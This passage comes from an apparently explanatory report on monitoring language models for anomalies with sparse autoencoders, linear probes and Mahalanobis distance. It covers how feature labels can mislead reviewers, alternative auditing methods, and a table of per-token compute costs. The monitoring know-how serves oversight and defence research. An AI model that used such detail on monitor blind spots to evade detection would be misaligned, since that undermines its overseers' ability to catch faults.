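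The same labels could also make the reviewer dismiss a real alarm. OpenAI's top-ranked misalignment feature, for example, had a harmless-sounding description. If the reviewer dismissed one real alarm in five because of such labels, the share of anomalies found would fall from 90% to 72%.

An operator could measure the benefit by giving reviewers the same flagged answers with and without feature labels, then comparing their speed and accuracy. Some of the answers should come from a model with a known fault, and some of the labels should be misleading. The favourable ratings in the headline study are only indirect evidence, because the raters judged whether hypotheses about a dataset were helpful, not whether an individual answer was dangerous.

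Auditing a trained model is closer to a reviewer's job. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in the auditing challenge described earlier. But a reviewer can't use this method to find the cause of a flagged answer without the training data.

The most obvious alternative is to have another language model read the flagged answer and describe what is strange about it. This requires no SAE and may work just as well when the answer is visibly odd. Features are more likely to add information when nothing in the text looks odd, as when Claude's features for fake content rose on the test prompts alone.

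### What each method costs to run

The size of each calculation gives an estimate of the compute needed to score a token. Llama 3.1 8B does about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of those 4,096 numbers by one weight. The full Mahalanobis distance uses a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and an SAE's encoder needs 4,096 weights for every feature.

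| Method, at one layer | Multiplications per token | Compared with the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Raw Mahalanobis distance | 17 million | 0.2% |
| SAE with 131,072 features | 537 million | 7% |
| SAE with 1 million features | 4.1 billion | 51% |

These figures leave out the decoder, which adds little because only a few features fire. Actual delays also depend on the hardware and software. Marks, discussing a different use of SAEs, guessed that a handful of SAE calls wouldn't slow a small model much. That is plausible for the smaller dictionary at one layer, but monitoring ten layers would add about 67% to the model's computation.

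Training an SAE is a larger obstacle. DeepMind's probe training set would contain about 800,000 tokens if its prompts averaged 200 tokens each. Ghosh and colleagues' fully trained SAEs used 500 million, about 600 times as many. A probe needs labels, which can cost more than computation, but an operator may be able to start from a public dataset. An operator can also fine-tune a published SAE on some chat data, as Smith and colleagues recommend.

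An operator can avoid most of the extra computation by using an SAE only to explain alarms. The operator would score every token with the raw Mahalanobis distance, then rerun only the flagged answers through the model and encode them with the SAE. If the distance flagged 1% of answers, this would add about 1.3% to the model's computation with the smaller dictionary, instead of 7%. This would miss anything that only the novelty count could detect, and the features that fired unusually might not be the reason the distance was high. But the two scores performed similarly on Llama, so it is a reasonable way to get explanations without encoding every token.
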